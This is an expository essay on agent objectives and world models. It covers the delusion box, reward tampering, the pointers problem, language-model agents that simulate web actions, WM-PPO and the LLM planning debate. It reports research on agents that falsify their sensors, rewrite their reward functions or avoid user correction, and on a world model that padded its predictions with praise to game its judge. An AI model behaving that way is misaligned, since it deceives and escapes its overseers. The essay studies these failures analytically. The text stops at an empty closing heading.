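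As of November 22, 2026, ARC Prize's results table lists newer scores of 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't separate the two harnesses, and its entry for GPT-6, 99.95 percent, matches the Provider Adapter result, so these figures shouldn't be compared with 62.7. Other recent models score much lower. Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 81.7 percent on the older ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't require interaction.

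ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for the mechanics and its own shorthand for tracking the state. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. This is good evidence that a system can build a small world model it wasn't given and plan with it.

It is less clear how new these worlds were to the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and compares the model's result on that format with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar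 way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended real world. The games leave out slip rates, noisy screens, and most of what makes an agent part of its environment. The grid doesn't change while the model thinks, and the score counts only in-game actions, so a model can reason for an hour before a move without using up anything it needs to win.

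## What the score refers to, and what happens when the model changes

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the software signals when a player has completed a level, so a player can rebuild its model of the game without losing track of what counts as winning. The mug robot gets no such signal, so its designer has to choose what the score is defined on. There are three main candidates. As before, $h = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the history of observations and actions.

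| The score depends on | Formula |
|---|---|
| observations alone, including any reward signal | $u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_t)$ |
| the state of the world, as the model estimates it | $u(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, v(s)$ |
| the whole history | $u(h)$ can be any function of $h$ |

Suppose success adds 10 to the score and each action subtracts 1. The robot can hold a photograph of a mug in front of its camera (one action), fetch the real mug (three), or ask the mug's owner and then fetch it (four). If the score depends on observations, success means the last camera image shows a mug in the gripper. If it depends on states, the gripper must actually hold the mug. If it depends on histories, the designer can also require that the robot asked first.

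| Plan | Score on observations | Score on states | Score on histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold up a photograph | **9** | −1 | −1 |
| Fetch the mug | 7 | **7** | −3 |
| Ask, then fetch the mug | 6 | 6 | **6** |

Each score ranks a different plan highest. The state score can rule out the photograph only because the model takes the robot's actions into account. The image alone isn't enough to distinguish the photograph from what it shows.

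### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of agent would choose to falsify their own inputs. They placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program $d$. The world responds with an observation $o^e$, the box applies $d$ to it, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

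They considered four variants of AIXI, the idealized agent that weighs every computable environment, and assumed each had explored enough to be confident that the box exists.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in its observations | yes | the box can set every reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal, defined by observations, as early as possible | yes | faking the observations is quicker than doing the work |
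| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | yes | a constant signal is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | the number of hypotheses its observations rule out | not consistently | a signal it wrote itself can't tell it about the rest of the world |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ its average reward without the box. If it uses the box, it can expect at least $P \cdot 1$ per step. If it doesn't, it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1-P) \cdot 1$. It will therefore use the box once

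$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly uses the box only if it is at least 67 percent sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 has to be 91 percent sure. The goal-seeking agent halves the value of its goal for each step of waiting. If one fake image is enough and the real errand takes three actions, it uses the box when the probability $P$ that the box exists is above $2^{1-3} = 0.25$.

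Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not complete proofs. They also note that the reinforcement-learning agent only has to falsify its reward and can still see the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves. In a further version, the world can overwrite the agent's code. An agent that can always give itself a reward of 1 can then gain only more time, and in the special case they analyze, its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact.

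The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the trap, but nobody could use it to fetch a mug.

### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, kept the box and changed the score. His agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment, then scores a history by what the model infers about hidden states:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is a possible sequence of the model's internal states.

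In his main example, the world has three yes-or-no variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. With probability 0.99, $s$ becomes "yes" if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was "yes", and "no" otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent sees $s$ and $v$, or it can replace both readings with values of its choice. It earns 1 whenever it correctly names $r$, the variable it can't see.

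An agent that leaves its sensors alone always knows $r$, because it saw the same value as $s$ one step earlier. If it replaces the readings, it has to predict $s$ from memory. The reliability of its guesses soon falls to 99 percent and approaches 50 percent as the random changes accumulate. Its model predicts this loss, so the agent doesn't fake its observations. Faking them wouldn't raise its score anyway, because the score depends on $r$ and not on what the sensors show.

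Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes that the incentive to keep observing disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has an accurate model. He concedes in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that the method requires an accurate model, but adds that agents without one have simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their goals.

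One larger gap is that the designer has to write the score before the agent has learned its model. The score therefore has to be a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in the model. It may match nothing, or several things. Another larger gap arises when the agent is still learning which score is right. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such an agent may steer the evidence toward a score that is easier to satisfy, without tampering with its sensors. For example, a robot that is unsure whether its owner wants tea or quiet could avoid the owner until "quiet" seems more likely.

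### Judging the future by the present score

An agent that is part of its own world may also be able to rewrite its scoring program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess agent that sends its moves as text and discovers that a certain command sets its utility to 1 forever. If the agent plans to maximize whatever its scoring program will output, its best action is to send that command.

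The remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for self-rewriting programs, is to judge predicted futures by the present reward function. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at time $t$. An agent planning at time $k$ then replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The chess agent's current scoring function treats a future in which the agent loses as a loss, even if the scoring program outputs 1 in that future.

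This protects the present function even if it is wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

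| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the rewards it will receive | makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Uses the present reward function and foresees that a changed one would redirect its later actions | avoids the user and the squares, and collects rocks |
| Uses the present reward function and plans as if it would never change | doesn't avoid the user, gets corrected, and collects diamonds |
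| Treats the user's intended reward as unknown and learns about it | goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The two papers differ on whether foresight is good. According to the 2016 paper, the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. In the grid, only the agent that does this avoids correction. Whether a designer should want foresight depends on whether accidental changes to the reward function are more dangerous than mistakes already in it.

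The results also depend on assumptions, such as that other people don't respond to the reward function itself. If a colleague helps only robots that have a cooperative reward function, a robot has a reason to change its own. This remedy also doesn't remove the photograph problem, because an unchanged reward function can still receive false inputs. Everitt and colleagues treat that problem separately. The fourth agent depends on the designer's assumptions about how the user's behavior reveals the intended reward. It may ignore a correction that it judges uninformative, or press the user too hard for information.

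### What a per-step reward can express

Most of these agents add up the rewards from each step, usually Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that maximizing the expected sum of such rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. An example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies satisfy this task (always left, always right, always up and always down), but no reward function makes exactly these four better than all others.

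Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose the mug robot alternates between the kitchen and the office, and its designer wants it to use a different arm in each room to spread the wear. Let $k_L$ and $k_R$ be the total discounted rewards for using the left or right arm in the kitchen, and $o_L$ and $o_R$ the totals for the office. The two acceptable policies earn $k_L + o_R$ and $k_R + o_L$. The two unacceptable ones earn $k_L + o_L$ and $k_R + o_R$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

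Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists. A policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, so each requirement that an acceptable policy have a higher value than some other policy becomes a linear inequality, which a standard solver can handle. In small random environments, under nearly every setting they tried, some randomly chosen tasks had no suitable reward function. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both, so the designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

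Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories instead of policies. The preferences can also compare gambles, such as an even chance of two histories. Five axioms are together necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward:

1. *Completeness.* For any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
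3. *Independence.* Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference.
4. *Continuity.* If A is at least as good as B and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

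The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value represents the preferences. The fifth requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

where $t \cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by history $A$. Utility then breaks down into $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, a reward for the present step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

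The robot that has to ask before taking a mug fails this test. Let $t$ be "ask", $A$ be "fetch the mug" and $B$ be "stay in the hall". From the first example, $u(A) = -3$, $u(B) = 0$, $u(t \cdot A) = 6$ and $u(t \cdot B) = -1$. The axiom requires $7 = \gamma(t) \cdot (-3)$, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be $-7/3$. It is negative because asking first reverses which option scores higher, which a discount between 0 and 1 cannot do.

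The first four axioms still hold, so a reward that depends on the history exists. The reward for each step is the amount by which the step changes $u$. To compute it, the robot may have to remember everything that has happened, but adding less than the full history to the state is usually enough. If the state records whether the robot has asked, "fetch with permission" and "fetch without permission" become different steps, and the designer can reward only the first. The designer can solve the wear problem in a similar way, by having the state record which arm the robot used last.

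Other goals violate the earlier axioms. Suppose a designer wants the fastest route on which the chance of breaking the mug is at most 10 percent. The fast route takes two minutes with a 20 percent chance of breakage, and the slow route takes four minutes with none, so the designer prefers the slow one. If a coin toss decides whether the trip takes place at all, the fast route's overall risk falls to 10 percent, which is within the limit, and the designer prefers it instead. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained problems can also violate continuity.

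How much this weakens the reward hypothesis depends on whether one considers such goals legitimate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasizes that a reward function can't encode a goal whose parts are incomparable, because completeness requires every pair to be comparable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "Always be able to get back to the charger," which seems a reasonable thing to ask of a robot.

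### When the new model has different states

When an agent replaces its model, a score on states may no longer make sense. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to. A score on observations has the advantage that it still makes sense after the model changes, because the sensors stay the same.

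De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into old ones and carry the utility across. Let $\phi(s \mid s')$ be the probability that new state $s'$ corresponds to old state $s$. The new utility is

$$U_1(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_0(s).$$

To find $\phi$, he also fits a map in the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the old and new transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state, all written as matrices. A program adjusts both maps so that, as nearly as possible,

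$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi, \qquad T_0^x \approx \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\phi, \qquad A_0 \approx A_1\phi^{-1}.$$

Under the first condition, one can predict an action's result in the new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the result back. This is an approximate form of bisimulation, the rule for merging states without losing predictions, applied between two models. De Blanc measures the mismatch with KL divergence.

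In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting values and reported the best result:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
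|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| New utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The third row is de Blanc's case, and the answer is intuitive. The last row applies his mapping to a different goal and shows where it becomes arbitrary. Old square 3 was both "the third from the left" and "the one next to the right end". In the new corridor, those descriptions fit squares 3 and 4 respectively. The designer may have meant either, but the old utility function doesn't record which. The mapping gives full utility to square 4 and half to square 3, a compromise that follows from the shape of the corridor, not the designer's reasons.

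De Blanc's example works so well partly because a sensor identifies the goal square. He also observes that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original. That is a fair description of the old squares, which come back as themselves at least 85 percent of the time, but the new middle square comes back as itself only 28 percent of the time.

The search found several local optima, so the agent's new goal could depend on where the program started. The criterion also gives transitions and sensor readings equal weight, with no argument that this is right for values. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. A faster search wouldn't settle what the designer meant by square 3. The mapping depends only on the structure of the two models, so it can't reflect a distinction that mattered to the designer but affects neither movements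 nor sensor readings.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc could write down both the old and new models, but when an AI system is supposed to serve a person, the old model is in the person's head. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. For instance, people care about a friend's happiness, which they infer but never observe.

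Asking people to rank outcomes is therefore not enough. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures from two possible worlds. A genocide is taking place in one of them, but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, even though they would prefer the one without the genocide. *The pointers problem distilled* argues that an AI trained on such rankings will optimize people's estimates of their values. The delusion box has the same problem, with sensor readings in place of people's estimates.

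The mug robot could run into the same problem if its owner wants a clean mug and judges the results from photographs. Wiping the mug takes one action, washing it takes five, and the photographs look the same. A robot that maximizes the owner's ratings will wipe it. Better photographs would help with this case, but two difficulties would remain even if the robot knew every physical fact about the mug:

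- *The concept may fit several variables.* The robot's model might contain bacterial counts and detergent residue, but no variable called "clean". Many combinations of thresholds could fit all the owner's past judgments and still disagree about the next mug.
- *The concept may fit nothing.* If the owner wants their lucky mug, the robot's model has no variable for luck. It could look for the mug that the owner *believes* to be lucky, but then a convincing replica would do just as well, and the owner would probably object to that.

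A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, tries to separate several related problems that people call by this name, which helps in judging proposed solutions. If a neural network contains a variable that closely matches "clean", the concept exists in both models, but the designer still has to identify that variable and make the score depend on it. Even then, the match might hold only for the kinds of mug the network was trained on.

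Designers can also have the agent treat the person's values as unknown and learn about them, as the fourth agent in the diamond grid does. This gives the robot a reason to ask whether a wiped mug counts as clean. But the designer still has to specify how the owner's answers depend on what the owner values. If that rule assumes the owner can see bacteria, the robot will wrongly take "looks fine to me" to mean that the owner doesn't mind bacteria on the mug.

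A more radical objection is that there may be no utility function to translate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single function can combine them. But by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, even very complicated preferences have a utility function if they satisfy the first four axioms, so the argument has to show that real values violate at least one of them. The most plausible candidate is completeness, since people often can't say which of two very different outcomes is better. The pointers problem would remain even without completeness, because an owner who can't decide between two mugs may still want whichever one the robot brings to be clean.

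## Agents built on language models

An owner who wants a clean mug can tell a robot so in plain words, and a large language model has read enough about washing up to make something of the request. That is one reason developers now build many agents around such models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in huge amounts of text. The agent reads its goal and latest observation as text and writes its next action as text. If it simply carries out the first action it writes, it is acting from a policy. To plan, it needs the same parts as any other planning agent:

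| Part | What fills the role | With the mug |
|---|---|---|
| State | the text in the model's context, meaning everything it reads before it writes | "Goal: bring the mug to the hall. You are in the hall. The kitchen door is open." |
| World model | a language model that writes the next observation, or a program that computes it | "You are in the kitchen. On the counter you see a mug." |
| Score | the model's own rating, a trained value function, or an external checker | "80 percent likely to succeed" |

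A language model's context has limited room, so designers choose what to keep in it. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent the goal, the current observation, the five most recent observations and actions, and a list of available actions or objects. It treats this text as a sufficient state, but the text may no longer include a mug that the agent saw ten steps ago. Web agents have a similar problem. The agents in *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) read an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page, which covers only the part currently in view.

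### From rated thoughts to simulated clicks

Two methods from 2023 added explicit search to language models. In Tree of Thoughts, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, a model writes several possible next steps toward a solution and rates each one, and a search program keeps the best and can return to earlier ones. In Reasoning via Planning, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, the model also predicts the state that each action would produce, and Monte Carlo tree search selects which predicted states to explore.

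An agent can easily return to an earlier step in a puzzle, but often can't on a live website, where it may already have placed an order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, an agent that simulates possible actions before choosing one. When looking for a disk in an online shop, it considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o describes the page that would follow each action, and the agent scores these predictions. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

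The 2024 paper on web agents found that the language models of the time were bad at predicting the effects of their own clicks, but chose better when they were given those effects. Later systems therefore trained the world model separately. *RLVR-World* (2025) uses one model to propose actions, a second to predict their outcomes and a third to score those outcomes. Its web agents improved after reinforcement learning made the second model's predictions more accurate. The agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) can also reject every proposed action. If all the simulated outcomes get low confidence scores, it sends the reasons back to the model that proposes actions to get new proposals.

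A recording used for training contains only the action that someone took. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) points out that ranking actions also requires knowing what the alternatives would have done. It asks whether a world model trained to write out the next page is the most useful kind for ranking actions.

### How well language models predict the next observation

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as world models in five text environments. They recorded tens of thousands of runs, mostly by GPT-4o, and trained two small open models to predict what the environment would print next. The table gives the results for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real text and reward exactly.

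| Environment | Best untrained model, given three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency over whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not measured |

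To measure consistency, the researchers let an agent complete tasks inside the world model and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it acted directly in the real environment.

Exact matching can mislead, as the TextWorld results show. If every mismatch were a real error, a ten-step run would be error-free only 3 percent of the time ($0.706^{10}$), yet consistency is 92 percent. Many mismatches must therefore be harmless, such as a different wording for the same state. In WebShop, the exact-match score is higher but consistency is lower, because the world model has to invent search results and the agent then shops for products that may not exist. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, consistency for GPT-4o rose from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

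For the ALFWorld and SciWorld figures, the world model had an important advantage because it received a full description of the initial state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as a mug in a closed drawer. It only had to predict what each action would do, without inferring where hidden objects were.

The training data also limited which agents the model could simulate. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, a world model trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a consistency of 49 percent for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which makes different mistakes. Training on runs from four agents raised consistency to 81 percent.

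Li and colleagues then used the WebShop model to check purchases, which an agent cannot undo. The agent bought an item only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. Claude Sonnet 4.5's task success rate rose from 61 to 65 percent with up to four checks, but was only 62 percent with up to 50. The researchers suspect that repeated checks push the agent into situations unlike the training data. The study doesn't address how an agent could keep learning without forgetting, according to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*.

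Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on a much larger scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models that learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains: software tools, web search, command-line terminals, programming, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. Even the graphical domains appear as text. To evaluate the models, the team had GPT-5.2 compare each predicted observation with the real one on five criteria, using 2,170 real interactions.

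The larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100 on a benchmark that its own developers built, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The effect of the training is clearer from the model's earlier score of 54.7. Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five criteria. A model can't work out what a website published this morning the way it can work out the error message that a faulty program will produce.

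A language model that acts as judge can also give inaccurate predictions high scores. During training, the world model learned to add praise to its predictions, such as a statement that the operation had completed successfully with all fields correct, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. To counter this, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that check the output and required exact matches wherever only one output could be right.

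Agents can practice inside such a simulator, but the simulator needs information about the hidden state. With simulated software tools, ordinary practice lowered an agent's success rate on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 percent. The rate rose to 36.1 percent when the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state and instructions to inject particular errors.

World-model training also helped a model that chose its own actions. After learning to predict observations, the model solved 39.6 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 33.3 percent, and 78.3 percent of the predictions it wrote while working were correct, up from 69.9 percent. The team compared the model only before and after this training, so the result doesn't show how much a similar amount of other training would have helped.

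### WM-PPO, which separates predicting from scoring

In many of these systems, it is hard to tell whether a bad choice came from the prediction or the score. Gao and colleagues tested the two separately while developing *WM-PPO*. The name comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses a learned value function, called a *critic*, to make small changes to a policy. In WM-PPO, the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for finishing a task within 40 steps, so a state's value is the current policy's probability of success from that state.

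The policy, world model and critic are separately trained versions of one language model with 4 billion parameters. In the first experiment, on ALFWorld, the agent chose each action in five steps:

1. The policy writes four possible actions.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action.
3. A fixed rule adds the action and the predicted observation to the present text, which gives a predicted state.
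4. The critic estimates the probability of success from that state.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

The researchers kept the policy and critic fixed and changed only the method of choosing:

| How the agent chooses among the four actions | Games completed |
|---|---|
| Takes the first one | 54.4% |
| Takes the most common one (majority vote) | 56.9% |
| Critic, using predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
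| Critic, using predictions from the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, using the true next observations | 70.4% |

The trained world model therefore gave most of the benefit of knowing what would really happen. Its predictions were exact for 99.7 percent of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects. When the researchers removed newly revealed objects from the true observations, the success rate dropped from 70.4 to 59.1 percent, so information about these objects matters, and even an inexact guess about what is in a cupboard can evidently help.

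WM-PPO predicts a single text and doesn't represent the other possibilities. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the mug is in a closed cupboard, and the robot's probability of success is 0.9 if it finds the mug there and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the robot opens the cupboard, its overall probability of success is $0.4 \cdot 0.9 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.66$. But the most likely observation is a cupboard without the mug, so the critic evaluates only that case and returns 0.5, which undervalues opening the cupboard.

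The critic's errors are harder to judge. The researchers tried different actions at randomly chosen states and estimated each action's probability of success from three continuations. Among 195 pairs of actions whose estimates differed, the critic gave the higher value to the action with the higher estimate in only 57 percent. It did so in 53 percent of the half with the most similar critic values, and in 71 percent of the quarter with the largest gaps between those values. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded all three times and the other never did, and the critic gave the successful action the higher value in 11 of them.

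Part of the disagreement must come from the test. If two actions have true success rates of 60 and 50 percent, estimates based on three tries each will often rank the worse one higher. When the two estimates differ, even a perfect critic would agree with their ranking only about 63 percent of the time. A critic that recognizes the few decisive choices can also raise the success rate even if it misranks nearly equal actions.

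The full method uses these comparisons to train the policy. Suppose the mug robot's policy writes "go to office" three times and "go to kitchen" once, and the critic gives the predicted states values of 0.5 and 0.8. Majority vote would send the robot to the office. WM-PPO gives each sample $k$ the training signal

$$A_k = w\,(z_k - \bar z),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for the preferred action and 0 otherwise, and $\bar z$ is the average of the four. With $w = 1$, "go to kitchen" gets $+\tfrac34$ and each "go to office" gets $-\tfrac14$, so the policy becomes more likely to choose the kitchen. The average predicted value, $(3 \cdot 0.5 + 0.8)/4 = 0.575$, also serves as an extra target for the critic's estimate of the present state.

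The weight $w$ comes from real outcomes. The agent sometimes returns to an earlier state, tries a different action and plays on to the end. If the preferred actions have recently led to better results at a given size of value gap, $w$ is high for gaps of that size. Otherwise, it can fall to zero.

After training, the policy acts without the world model or critic. The table lists its success rates on ALFWorld and the harder ScienceWorld (which Li and colleagues call SciWorld).

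| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with about as much real interaction | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with more interaction | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Best of three refined versions of PPO | 87.2% | 46.5% |
| Comparing actions by directly learned action values | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| WM-PPO without the extra target for the critic | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

The fourth and fifth rows give the cleanest test of prediction, because those agents differ only in how they score the four actions. The agent that predicts the next state before scoring did better by 4 percentage points on ALFWorld and 1 on ScienceWorld. This is weak evidence that prediction helps, because the results of the method that scores actions directly varied by about 9 points between training runs on ALFWorld. Using the predictions to improve the critic produced a clearer gain on ScienceWorld.

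A control in the same study shows that training on a score with no outside evidence can make an agent worse. The researchers trained a policy to repeat the most common of its four sampled actions, and its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 27 percent to 17 percent.

WM-PPO needed about three to four times as many GPU-hours as PPO for a similar amount of interaction with the environment. Gao and colleagues tested it mainly on one small model and two text environments, and they trained most of the competing methods only once. WM-PPO also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a live website usually can't do.

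### The dispute over planning

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether language models can plan without such additions. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave models classical planning problems. GPT-3 did badly even on simple ones. GPT-4 did somewhat better at stacking blocks, but failed when the researchers renamed the actions and objects in the same problems.

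Kambhampati concluded that the models were producing plausible guesses. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he recommended using an external verifier to check each plan and return criticism until a plan passes. If the model proposes "grasp the mug, go to the kitchen, go to the hall", the verifier reports that the robot isn't in the kitchen when it tries to grasp, and the model generates another plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) develops this scheme. The verifier provides the guarantee that a plan is correct, so the model's guesses don't have to be reliable. Asking the model to check itself provides no such guarantee, and studies cited in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) found that language models struggled to correct their own plans.

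The claim that language models can't find plans no longer holds for newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose results include models from 2026. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas the block problems in a common earlier benchmark needed at most 16. The language models worked without tools. A disguised version of the tasks replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

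| System | Tasks solved of 360 | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner tested) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the disguised domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But in the four it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had before they were disguised. Memory of familiar domains therefore can't explain most of its success.

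The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini solved all 45 Spanner tasks while the best classical planner solved 38, but it solved only 16 of the Rovers tasks while LAMA solved 34. The classical planners ran on one processor core with a 30-minute limit, while the language models needed far more computing power and energy. Any valid plan counted, whatever its length, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners remain decisively better at finding the shortest plan.

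Kambhampati's argument for verifiers largely holds despite these results. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan and rejected the invalid ones, although it gave the models no feedback. Without a checker, a user who received a 300-step plan from Gemini wouldn't know whether it worked. A language model's failure to find a plan also doesn't prove that none exists.

Planning ability may not be a single skill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analyzed answers to 1,040 questions about parts of the planning process. The results fit two separate abilities. One is reasoning about single actions, such as whether a robot can grasp a mug now and what would change if it did. The other is reasoning about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state, or which facts every plan must make true. Larger models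 and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for tracking unexplored states, visited states and dead ends, as a search program would. For seven of the eight models that could use the files, this didn't improve overall accuracy over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to systems like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

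### World models written as programs

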